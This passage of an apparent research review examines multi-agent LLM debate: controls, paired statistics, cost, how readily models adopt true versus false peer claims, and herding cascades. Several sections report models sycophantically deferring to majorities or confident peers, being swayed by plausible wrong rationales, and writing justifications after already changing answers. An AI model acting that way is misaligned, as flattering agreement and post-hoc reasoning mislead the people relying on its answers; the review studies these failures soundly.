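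| From no peers to peer answers and reasoning | 107 | 107 | 0 |

When agents reconsidered their answers without seeing their peers' responses, the group vote was right on 55 more questions, a gain of 1.1 percentage points. Adding the peers' answers and reasoning changed whether the vote was right on 214 questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out, and token use rose by 57%. A study that compared only round 0 with the full exchange would have found the same 1.1-point gain and credited it to debate.

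Some of those 214 changes would probably have happened anyway, since two no-peer runs would also differ from each other. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which tested open-weight models, also found many gains and losses that offset each other, leaving debate only slightly ahead of voting on average.

Hao and colleagues' result covers one exchange among copies of an older model on multiple-choice questions. The agents reconsidered only questions on which they had disagreed, so no condition could correct a unanimous mistake.

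### The unrelated-text control

A shared transcript shows an agent its peers' views, but it also lengthens the prompt, which can confuse a small model whatever the text is about. To separate these effects, Bertalanič and Fortuna added a control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' reasoning about the current one.

The experiments used groups of ten identical agents on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. GSM-Hard consists of grade-school problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard was assembled for these experiments from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Agents answered once and then revised twice. In the debate condition, they read the responses of all nine peers before each revision. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, and every other test used 100 questions. The table gives vote accuracy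 in percent after the second revision, averaged over three runs.

| Model and task | No peers | Unrelated text | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

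Revising without peers did best or tied for best in five of the six rows. On GSM-Hard, Ministral lost 17 points when it read unrelated text and another 11 when the text came from peers working on the same problem. Much of that loss therefore came from the extra text itself. Qwen did better with unrelated text than with no text, perhaps because the agents picked up useful arithmetic methods from it. The control isn't perfect, since Qwen agents read about 11,000 tokens per GSM-Hard question with unrelated text and 16,000 in debate.

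The Qwen results also show how much agents can improve by revising their answers without peers. In round 0, at least one of the ten agents was right on 39.7% of GSM-Hard questions, so the vote can't have scored higher than that. After two revisions without peers, the vote scored 61.0%. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed a gain of at least 19 points to debate, even though debate did slightly worse than this control. The first prompt limited agents to four lines of work, which may explain why revising helped so much.

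Debate had one promising result. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored 90% with debate, 87% with revising alone, and 86% with the round 0 vote. That lead is only three or four questions out of 100, and debate scored slightly below both alternatives on GSM-Hard.

### Reading the oracle gap and the rates of change

The largest oracle gap in these debates was 32.3 points, for Ministral on GSM-Hard. At least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 20.7%.

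A smaller gap isn't always better. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, the gap was 24.3 points with debate and 41.7 without peers, although the vote was more accurate without peers. Debate narrowed the gap because right answers disappeared from the group. Oracle accuracy, the share of questions on which at least one agent was right, was 69% after debate and 89% without peers. Many of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. Evaluations should always report oracle accuracy alongside the gap and track it over the rounds.

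The rates at which answers improve or get worse are also easy to misread. Let h be the share of right answers that become wrong in a round, and b the share of wrong answers that become right. If a share p of the answers is right beforehand, individual accuracy changes by

(1 − p)b − ph

This is positive only if p is below b / (b + h). For debating Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard, b was 18.9% and h was 12.9%, so the break-even point is 59.4%. Those agents ended with an individual accuracy of 59.9%, so at these rates further exchange would not have improved their accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat the higher rate of correction as a sign that individual agents were improving, and conclude that the vote lost those gains. By this formula, those gains may have been small.

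Their measure of "modal sycophancy", which reaches 85.5% in the main experiments, has a similar problem. They describe it as agents abandoning their own reasoning for the most common peer answer, but it also counts agents that gave that answer from the start. In the last round of the reasoning model's MMLU-Hard debates, the rate was 97.4% although only 2.2% of agents had changed their answers. Counting only the agents that switched to a peer's answer, and comparing that count with the no-peer control, avoids this problem.

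### Same model, several wordings

The control has to use the same model as the debate. Ji compared a GPT-5.5 Chat panel with single agents running other models. On VitaminC, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia text, the panel scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-5 mini but slightly lower than a reasoning model. As Ji points out, these comparisons are between whole systems, so they can't show what debate added.

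The control prompt also has to use the same wording as the debate prompt. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own earlier answers to 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. It changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt said to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt said to reconsider. If the debate prompt says "reconsider" and the control says "answer again", the effect of the wording could be mistaken for an effect of the peers.

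Prompt wording, group size and speaking order can also affect the results. On the disputed GPQA-Diamond questions, rephrasing the prompt lowered the conformity rate from 29.2% to 25.6%, and the rate ranged from 20.8% to 32.6% across groups of 3 to 11 agents, with no steady trend. In Ji's panels, changing the order in which the three agents spoke changed accuracy by 1.6 to 8 points, depending on the benchmark. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with two or three prompt wordings and, if agents speak in turn, with different speaking orders.

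The rate of answer changes measured on one model may not hold for another. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, it changed fewer, 48%. Comparing its answers one by one shows that some stable answers moved to a peer's. Subtracting one rate from the other would miss this and suggest that peers only made the model more stable.

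### How certain the result is

If two conditions use the same questions, compare them question by question. Suppose that, out of n questions, the vote becomes right on g and wrong on w when we move from one condition to the other. The difference in accuracy is (g − w)/n, and its standard error is

√(g + w − (g − w)²/n) / n

For the 107 gains and 107 losses among 4,900 questions, this gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.59 points, the same as Hao and colleagues report. The data are therefore consistent with a small benefit or a small harm from peer reasoning. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different questions would make the interval almost three times as wide. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired comparison for this reason.

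The formula also gives the number of questions a test needs. If the vote is right under one condition and wrong under the other on 10% of questions, a test needs about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points in accuracy. A test with 100 questions would reliably detect only a very large difference.

For individual accuracy and rates of change, the intervals have to allow for correlated answers to the same question. By the earlier formula for overlapping samples, m answers per question with a correlation of ρ make the standard error larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

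√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.7. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage.

A program can estimate the interval by resampling whole questions. It draws as many questions as the original set contains, allowing repeats, and keeps every answer to each one, across all agents, rounds, conditions and repeated runs. It then recalculates each measure, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The interval for each measure is the middle 95% of its results. Answers to different wordings of the same question also have to stay together, as they do in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this resampling.

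The margins of about 5.5 points that Bertalanič and Fortuna's accuracy table gives for the 100-question tests may be too small. They match the usual formula for 300 separate questions, but the tests used the same 100 questions three times. The true margin could be as high as the 9.8 points Bertalanič and Fortuna give elsewhere for a sample of 100. Debate's 28-point deficit for Ministral on GSM-Hard is too large for this to matter, but its deficits of three to six points on MMLU-Hard are less certain than the reported margins imply.

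With several conditions, one comparison may look significant by chance. Choosing the main comparison before running the test reduces this risk. That comparison is normally between vote accuracy with peer reasoning and vote accuracy with no peers. For the other comparisons, the *evalci* library can correct for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired method to more than two systems.

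### Cost per question

The test also needs an independent vote that uses as many tokens as the exchange. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the full exchange used 7,019 tokens per question and a single answer used 700, so a vote among ten independent answers would have used about the same number of tokens. They compared the exchange only with a vote among five.

Studies that did match the compute found little advantage for debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models. Three debating agents that answered three times each beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but did not detectably beat a vote of nine separate answers on either benchmark. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat, so there may be little reason to test many rounds.

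*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared voting and debate at 980 combinations of settings with equal token budgets. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of the combinations, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest when the budget was small, because reading other agents' responses left fewer tokens for reasoning, and it nearly disappeared when the budget was large.

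It helps to count tokens read and tokens written separately, because their prices differ. For each GSM-Hard question, Bertalanič and Fortuna's ten Qwen agents read 15,812 tokens and wrote 2,428 when debating, compared with 3,060 and 2,336 when revising alone. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens overall, but if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, it cost only 1.9 times as much.

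### A results table to fill in

The record of an experiment should include the models and their versions, the date, the task, the number of questions and agents, the exact prompts, the temperature, the token limit and the rule for breaking ties. Each round after round 0 should have its own copy of the table, with 95% intervals for the accuracies. Changed answers are counted relative to round 0, and newly right and newly wrong votes are counted relative to the no-peer condition in the same round.

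| | Round 0 vote | Equal-cost vote | No peers | Unrelated text | Peer answers | Peer answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | | | | | | |
| Vote accuracy | | | | | | |
| Oracle accuracy | | | | | | |
| Oracle gap | | | | | | |
| Agreement | | | | | | |
| Questions unanimous and wrong | | | | | | |
| Answers changed, right to wrong | – | – | | | | |
| Answers changed, wrong to right | – | – | | | | |
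| Answers changed, wrong to wrong | – | – | | | | |
| Votes newly right | | | – | | | |
| Votes newly wrong | | | – | | | |
| Unreadable answers | | | | | | |
| Tokens read per question | | | | | | |
| Tokens written per question | | | | | | |
| Cost per question | | | | | | |

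## Which arguments persuade, and whether the true ones do

An exchange generally improves on a vote only if agents adopt true claims more readily than false ones. In most of the experiments below they do, but often by a small margin. The number of peers who support a claim often influences agents more than whether it is true, and a plausible argument can help a false claim as much as a true one.

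A claim's persuasiveness is the rate at which agents adopt it after reading it. Researchers need to report this rate separately for true and false claims, because an agent that adopts half of what it reads may be learning from its peers or giving in to anyone who disagrees.

### How much more persuasive the truth has to be

Suppose an agent is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a peer contradicts it on every one. If the agent adopts 40% of the peer's true claims and 20% of its false ones, it corrects 40 wrong answers but abandons 180 right ones. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, even though the peer's true claims are twice as likely to persuade it as the false ones.

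*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent with accuracy a gains from this kind of disagreement only if it is more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% accuracy, it must be more than nine times as likely. This matches the earlier break-even formula for individual accuracy.

Tang and Lin tested five models on 1,989 yes-or-no decisions about biomedical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, with the relevant text in the prompt. After the model answered, the prompt said, without giving a reason, that another assistant, a specialist in the field, disagreed. Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The ratio was four to six for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and at most about three for GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Avoiding a loss of accuracy required a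 ratio of roughly five to nine, depending on the model. All five fell short, and their accuracy dropped by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. Tang and Lin also tried four newer models on 250 questions, and only Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answers selectively enough to avoid a loss.

This test is harsher than a real exchange because the other assistant always disagrees, so it is wrong whenever the model is right. Suppose instead that the peer in the example is also right on 900 questions and that its errors are unrelated to the agent's. The two then disagree on only 180 questions, and each is right on 90 of them. With the same adoption rates, the agent corrects 36 wrong answers and gives up 18 correct ones. When two agents are equally accurate, individual accuracy rises as long as they adopt true claims at a higher rate than false ones.

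### How many peers agree

In Hao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone were somewhat more likely to adopt true claims than false ones. After the adjustment for peer support described earlier, the gap was 8.8 points when they saw only answers (95% interval 4.3 to 13.4).

When agents could also read the reasoning, they adopted 40% of true claims, up from 33%, and 32% of false claims, up from 24%. The gap between the two rates was 8.3 points. Reading arguments made these agents easier to persuade but no better at telling which claims were true.

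The table shows the percentages before the adjustment.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | False claims, answers only | True claims, answers only | False claims, with reasoning | True claims, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 95.9 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 34.0 | 24.9 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

The bottom row gives the cleanest comparison because one dissenter always faces four agents that agree. Without reasoning, a dissenter with the right answer persuaded an agent three times as often as one with a wrong answer, but still failed in more than 80% of cases.

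In the top row, where the agent stands alone, false claims persuaded it more often than true ones. The study's counting method may explain part of this. An agent alone with the right answer has four wrong peers, so switching to any peer's answer counts as adopting a false claim. An agent alone with a wrong answer may have both right and wrong peers, and switching to another wrong answer doesn't count as adopting a true claim.

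Hao and colleagues also controlled how many peers were right. They took 250 GPT-4o agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, and showed each of them four peers' answers without the reasoning behind them.

| Right peers out of four | Agents that then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

In the first two conditions, three peers gave the same wrong answer. The conditions differed only in the fourth peer, which gave another wrong answer in one and the right answer in the other, so a lone right answer added 8.4 points. With two right and two wrong peers, most agents chose the right answer, so they had some ability to recognize it. But a majority of three had a strong influence whether it was right or wrong. When three peers were right, 89% of agents ended with the right answer, and when three gave the same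 wrong answer, 86% ended with a wrong one, although some of those had kept their own.

In the ordinary debates, agents seldom had a correct majority to follow. Of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, only 11% had three or four peers with the correct answer.

### What an argument adds to a false claim

Hao and colleagues tested how much a bad argument helps a wrong answer. They showed agents one peer that always proposed the same wrong answer to a given question, and varied only what the peer said in support of it. The peer stated the answer alone, asserted that it was correct, added general remarks with no information about the problem (such as that the option fitted the overall context of the question), or gave a plausible but wrong rationale.

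One of the wrong rationales was about a standard model of market volatility. It began with a true statement, that the model captures how turbulent periods cluster. It then added a false one, that the model also captures how losses tend to raise volatility more than gains do, which the basic version cannot do. A reader who recognized the true part might well have trusted the rest.

The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

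| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and general text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and plausible wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates are far higher than in an ordinary debate because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o agents had apparently moved from right to wrong after reading peers' reasoning. The prompt also told each agent that it had previously given the right answer, but this was true in only 253 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally given the same answer that the peer now proposed, so adopting it meant returning to its first choice.

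The selected cases also reflect GPT-4o's weaknesses, so it would be unfair to conclude from them that the other two models are harder to persuade. In a fairer comparison, Hao and colleagues used 14,055 cases in which both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus started with the right answer. Three peers then gave the same wrong answer and one gave the right answer, all without giving any reasoning. GPT-4o abandoned its right answer in 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%.

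The differences between the rows are more reliable than the rates, because every row uses the same cases. In all three models, a wrong rationale worked better than general text by 9 to 25 points. The rationale was also about 100 tokens longer, so length may account for some of the difference. The effect of general text varied between models, and in a second version of the experiment it raised GPT-4o's adoption by only two points over a bare answer. Neither version included true claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sound argument would have gained more.

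A second supporter may help a false claim about as much as an argument does. In *Agents Catching Agents* (2026), groups of agents answered medical exam questions while some of their peers endorsed a wrong answer. A single peer without a rationale had no effect in 20 cases, while two peers persuaded the group in 15 of 40. In a further test on hard questions, two peers who tied the wrong answer to details of the patient's case succeeded 85% of the time, and one such peer succeeded 73% of the time. One peer with a rationale did as well as two without, which seems at odds with the study's conclusion that the second peer matters and the rationale does not.

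Agents filter out some false information. In one set of runs in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents adopted misinformation 10 to 32% of the time and ordinary peer answers 26 to 71% of the time. The rate was lower for misinformation in all nine combinations of three models (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) and three question sets. Ordinary peer answers can also be wrong, so this is only a rough comparison of true and false claims. The pattern reversed in another set of runs, where Llama-3.3-70B adopted a plain false fact 60% of the time and ordinary peer answers only 7%.

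### Whether agents weigh the argument

Batra and colleagues removed either a peer's reasoning or its answer from the transcript to measure the influence of each separately. On Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the answer multiplied the odds that the reader would prefer the peer's answer to its own by about 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. The reasoning will often have made the answer obvious even with the final line removed, so the two effects aren't fully separate.

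Agents that changed their answer after reading their peers' responses had often settled on the new one before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents just after they had read those responses and made them answer immediately. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 65% on Qwen3.5-9B, 52% on Llama-3.1-8B and 49% on Gemma-4-E4B already gave the new one. In the control without peers, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%.

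An agent may therefore change its mind first and then write an explanation that only justifies the change. It may still have considered the quality of the argument, since a model can process an argument while reading it. But a careful-looking check in the transcript is weak evidence that the check determined the agent's answer.

### Who seems to be speaking

The same argument can be more persuasive when it is labelled as an expert's. Tang and Lin gave models an identical two-sentence argument, attributed to either an anonymous assistant or a specialist. With the specialist label, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. For four newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5), the average increase was 2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3).

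A model can reverse its answers more often without becoming less accurate. In the main test, the other assistant disagreed without giving a reason. Labeling that assistant a specialist, rather than leaving it anonymous, made GPT-4o-mini reverse more often and lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4 also reversed more often, but its accuracy barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed less often and became 2.4 points more accurate. Tang and Lin suggest that the label may have prompted Gemini to reread the evidence.

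Batra and colleagues compared professional status with track record by describing a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They also swapped the labels on the peer's text and the reader's own previous answer without changing either text. The table shows their results, converted to the factor by which each change multiplied the reader's odds of choosing the favored text's answer.

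| Change in the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer has a strong record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Peer is a professor instead of an ordinary person | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Peer's text appears as the reader's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Track record mattered more than status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to a source described as reliable is reasonable if the description is accurate, but the researchers invented these records, and the models could not check them.

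In the last row, these models favored text they took to be their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found mostly the opposite in *When Identity Skews Debate*. They extended their counting model of debate by letting an agent give different weights to its own previous answer and a peer's. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for its own answer and 2 for the peer's. If it adds one to each, it has a 3/7, or 43%, chance of choosing the peer's answer next. If it adds three for the peer and one for itself, the chance rises to 5/9, or 56%, although the peer has offered nothing new.

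They then measured how often agents that disagreed with a peer switched to its answer and how often they kept their own. Switching was more common in most combinations of four models and three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, the two rates differed by 61 points, but this gap almost vanished when the prompt no longer showed which agent had given each answer.

The two results are hard to reconcile, especially since both studies included Llama-3.1-8B. Batra and colleagues read the model's preference immediately after the messages, while the agents in the other study wrote a full response first, and the prompts also differed. Both studies show that labels can change an agent's answer when the arguments stay the same, but the direction of the effect may depend on the setup.

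### Confidence and style

Agents are barely more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, so an agent that defers to a more confident peer learns little about which answer is true. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents gave an average confidence of 99.5 out of 100 for right answers and 97.2 for wrong ones. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments with smaller models, the correlation between stated confidence and being right was between 0.02 and 0.17 before any exchange. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect and were generally as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

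In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one agent gave a true answer in neutral language, another argued for a false answer in a confident, forceful style, and a judge from the same model family chose between them. The judges, small open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, often chose the false answer with high confidence. Because the forceful agent always argued for the false answer, the experiment can't show how much that style would have helped a true answer.

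Arguments rated higher in quality can also be less persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models debated subjective questions and were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favored. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, their arguments against their own views tended to get higher quality ratings. Among human readers, one analysis in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that flattery was the only message feature examined that predicted success.

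### Agreeing for the sake of agreement

Agents may also adopt a claim because they tend to be agreeable. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. They had GPT-5-mini read debates between agents running Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B and score each agent from 0 to 100 on how much it merely echoed the others. On CommonsenseQA, these scores correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned a right answer during a disagreement.

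Yao and colleagues conclude that sycophancy causes agents to lose right answers, but their measures of sycophancy and of lost right answers overlap. They instructed the grader to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that switches from a right answer to a peer's wrong one is therefore likely to raise both measures, whether it switched out of sycophancy or because the peer's argument persuaded it.

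Their experiments with personas are better evidence. They wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony, and tried every pairing in two-agent debates. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without personas, and did worst when both were peacemakers. A Qwen agent and a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without personas, and did best when both were troublemakers.

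Making both Qwen agents as agreeable as possible lowered accuracy by less than two points. Making agents more independent raised it by about one point at most, and that gain partly reflects luck because it comes from the best of 81 combinations. If a built-in tendency to agree were the main reason these agents abandoned right answers, instructions to resist it would probably have helped more.

The words agents use also exaggerate how much they persuade one another. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate opinion questions. The share of replies expressing strong agreement was 10–19% under hostile instructions and 71–96% under friendly ones, but agents finished with their original choice in over 92% of comparisons.

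### Teams of unequal models

If agents could reliably recognize the better argument, a weak model would learn from a strong one and barely lower the strong one's accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, tested this with teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Alone, the three models scored 83%, 56% and 34% on MMLU. The table shows the accuracy of each team's vote, in percent, before and after two rounds of exchange, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

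| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
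| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 results for mixed teams, including all seven on CommonsenseQA. In many teams it kept falling from round to round. Most of the changes are small compared with the standard errors of one to four points, but the losses of 7 to 12 points are harder to attribute to chance.

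Mixed teams lost 2.0 points on average and teams of three copies of one model lost 2.5, so mixing models isn't clearly to blame, although the study emphasizes the harm that weak members do. Most of the damage came in teams that combined Mistral with one other model. Those teams lost 4.6 points on average, while teams of GPT and Llama gained 0.7 and the team with one GPT, one Llama and one Mistral agent gained 2.6. Still, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 74.8%, 82.6% and 93.2% on the three tasks, more than any team with only one GPT agent scored after debating. Someone with access to it would have done better to use it alone than to add two weaker models.

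Agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they gave up more right answers in the second exchange than in the first. These counts don't prove that false claims were more persuasive, because an agent that starts out mostly right has more right answers to lose. Some of the changes might also have happened without peers, since there was no control to test this. As in the GPT-4o debates, agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no peer shared it.

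Wynn and her co-authors also tried to discourage empty agreement by telling agents that they would earn a fixed payoff for each right answer and should maximize their total. This didn't reduce the number of right answers lost, and in many cases increased it. The agents may already have been trying to be right but couldn't tell which argument was better. A sentence about an imaginary payoff may also have little effect on a model.

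A team of unequal models can benefit from exchanging answers and arguments if the weaker model is the one that changes its answer. In *CRAwDAD*, DeepSeek-R1 started with lower scores than Qwen3 and accepted its partner's answer more often. When the two disagreed, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right answers wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 gained more from it. Before combining two models, a developer can test them on questions with known answers and count how often each persuades the other when exactly one is right.

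## Recognising herding and cascades

Agents can weigh one another's answers sensibly and still agree on a wrong one. Herding becomes a cascade when it reinforces itself, so that the first few answers determine the later ones, whatever the later agents would have judged alone. In the early 1990s, economists explained how this can happen among people, and researchers have since looked for the same pattern in groups of language models.

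### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another. Each person has some private evidence and sees what the earlier people chose, but not why. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behavior the same year.

The model applies equally to agents. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent has a private signal, such as a document that only it has read, which points to the right answer two times in three. The agents answer in turn. Each gives whichever answer is more likely given its signal and the earlier answers, and tosses a coin if A and B are equally likely.

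1. The first agent follows its signal.
2. The second agent can infer the first agent's signal from its answer. If its own signal agrees, it gives the same answer. If not, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the third agent sees two answers of A. This is 2.5 times as likely if A is right as if B is right. A private signal for B is only twice as likely if B is right as if A is right, so the third agent answers A even if its own signal points to B.
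4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have answered A whatever its signal was, so the third answer tells it nothing. It is in the same position as the third agent and also answers A, as does every agent after it.

If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel out, and the third agent starts again as if it were the first.

The first two answers are both right with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 5/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they differ, and the next two agents face the same odds. The chance that the cascade settles on the right answer is therefore

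(5/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 5/7

or about 71%. A cascade almost always starts early. After ten agents, the chance that none has started is about 0.05%, and a thousand more agents would add nothing.

| Procedure | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| One agent | 66.7% |
| Agents answering in turn, however many follow | 71.4% |
| Independent vote of 3 | 74.1% |
| Independent vote of 5 | 79.0% |
| Independent vote of 11 | 87.8% |

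Three agents voting separately do better than any number answering in turn. Counting votes at the end of the sequence doesn't help, because the cascade's answer always has the majority.

### Why the evidence gets lost

The group in this model loses information because agents see each other's answers but not the signals behind them, even though every agent reasons correctly and none wants to please the others. Bikhchandani and his co-authors compare this with a version in which everyone sees all the earlier signals. There, an agent that goes along with the majority still adds its own signal to the pool, and a long enough run of contrary signals overturns a wrong consensus. A shared transcript is closer to this second version if it includes each agent's evidence, and closer to the first if agents only write justifications for the majority's answer.

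More finely graded answers would also preserve information. In step 3, the third agent should be 56% sure of A if its signal points to B, and 83% sure if its signal points to A. If it stated that probability, the fourth agent could work out the third agent's signal. This requires agents to report their confidence accurately, but the GPT-4o agents described earlier were almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

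A cascade can look much stronger than it is, because however many agents join, it rests only on the evidence of those who started it. In the example, a public clue that is right just 56% of the time would be enough to make the next agent consult its own signal again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right 75% of the time, the chance of being in a correct cascade after 1,000 people is 81% with no public evidence, 86% with an average of one public signal, and 98% with an average of ten.

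### Taking turns and answering together

In basic multi-agent debate, every agent answers before it reads the others' answers, so round 0 records all the private signals. Ideal agents that read eleven such answers would all adopt the majority's choice and be right 88% of the time. More rounds of bare answers would change nothing, because they would add no new evidence.

Real agents may count those later answers as new evidence anyway, like the agents in the counting model, and become too sure of the majority's answer. Simultaneous rounds can therefore still produce herding, but the round 0 answers remain available for comparison. When agents speak in turn and each reads the earlier answers, most never answer independently.

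The best-known human comparison with repeated rounds is a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing. People answered factual questions and could revise their estimates, in some conditions after learning others' estimates. Social influence made the estimates less diverse without making the group's collective estimate more accurate.

In a made-up example, five people estimate a quantity as 50, 80, 100, 130 and 240, and the true value is 70. Their average is 120. If everyone moves halfway toward the average, the estimates become 85, 100, 110, 125 and 180. The average is still 120, so it is just as wrong, but the group looks more certain because the range has halved. The range also no longer includes the true value.

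### A music chart made by language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested for cascades on a much larger scale. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in which people chose songs by unknown bands, with or without seeing how often earlier participants had downloaded each one.

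The new study used 48 songs generated by an AI music service, so the models couldn't have met them in training. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It read the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each of the four to others. It heard no music. Thirteen models took part, each in its own separate groups, which the study calls worlds:

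- In one independent world of 1,440 agents, nobody saw what others had recommended.
- In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the titles in random order.
- In eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, they saw the same counts, with the most recommended songs at the top.

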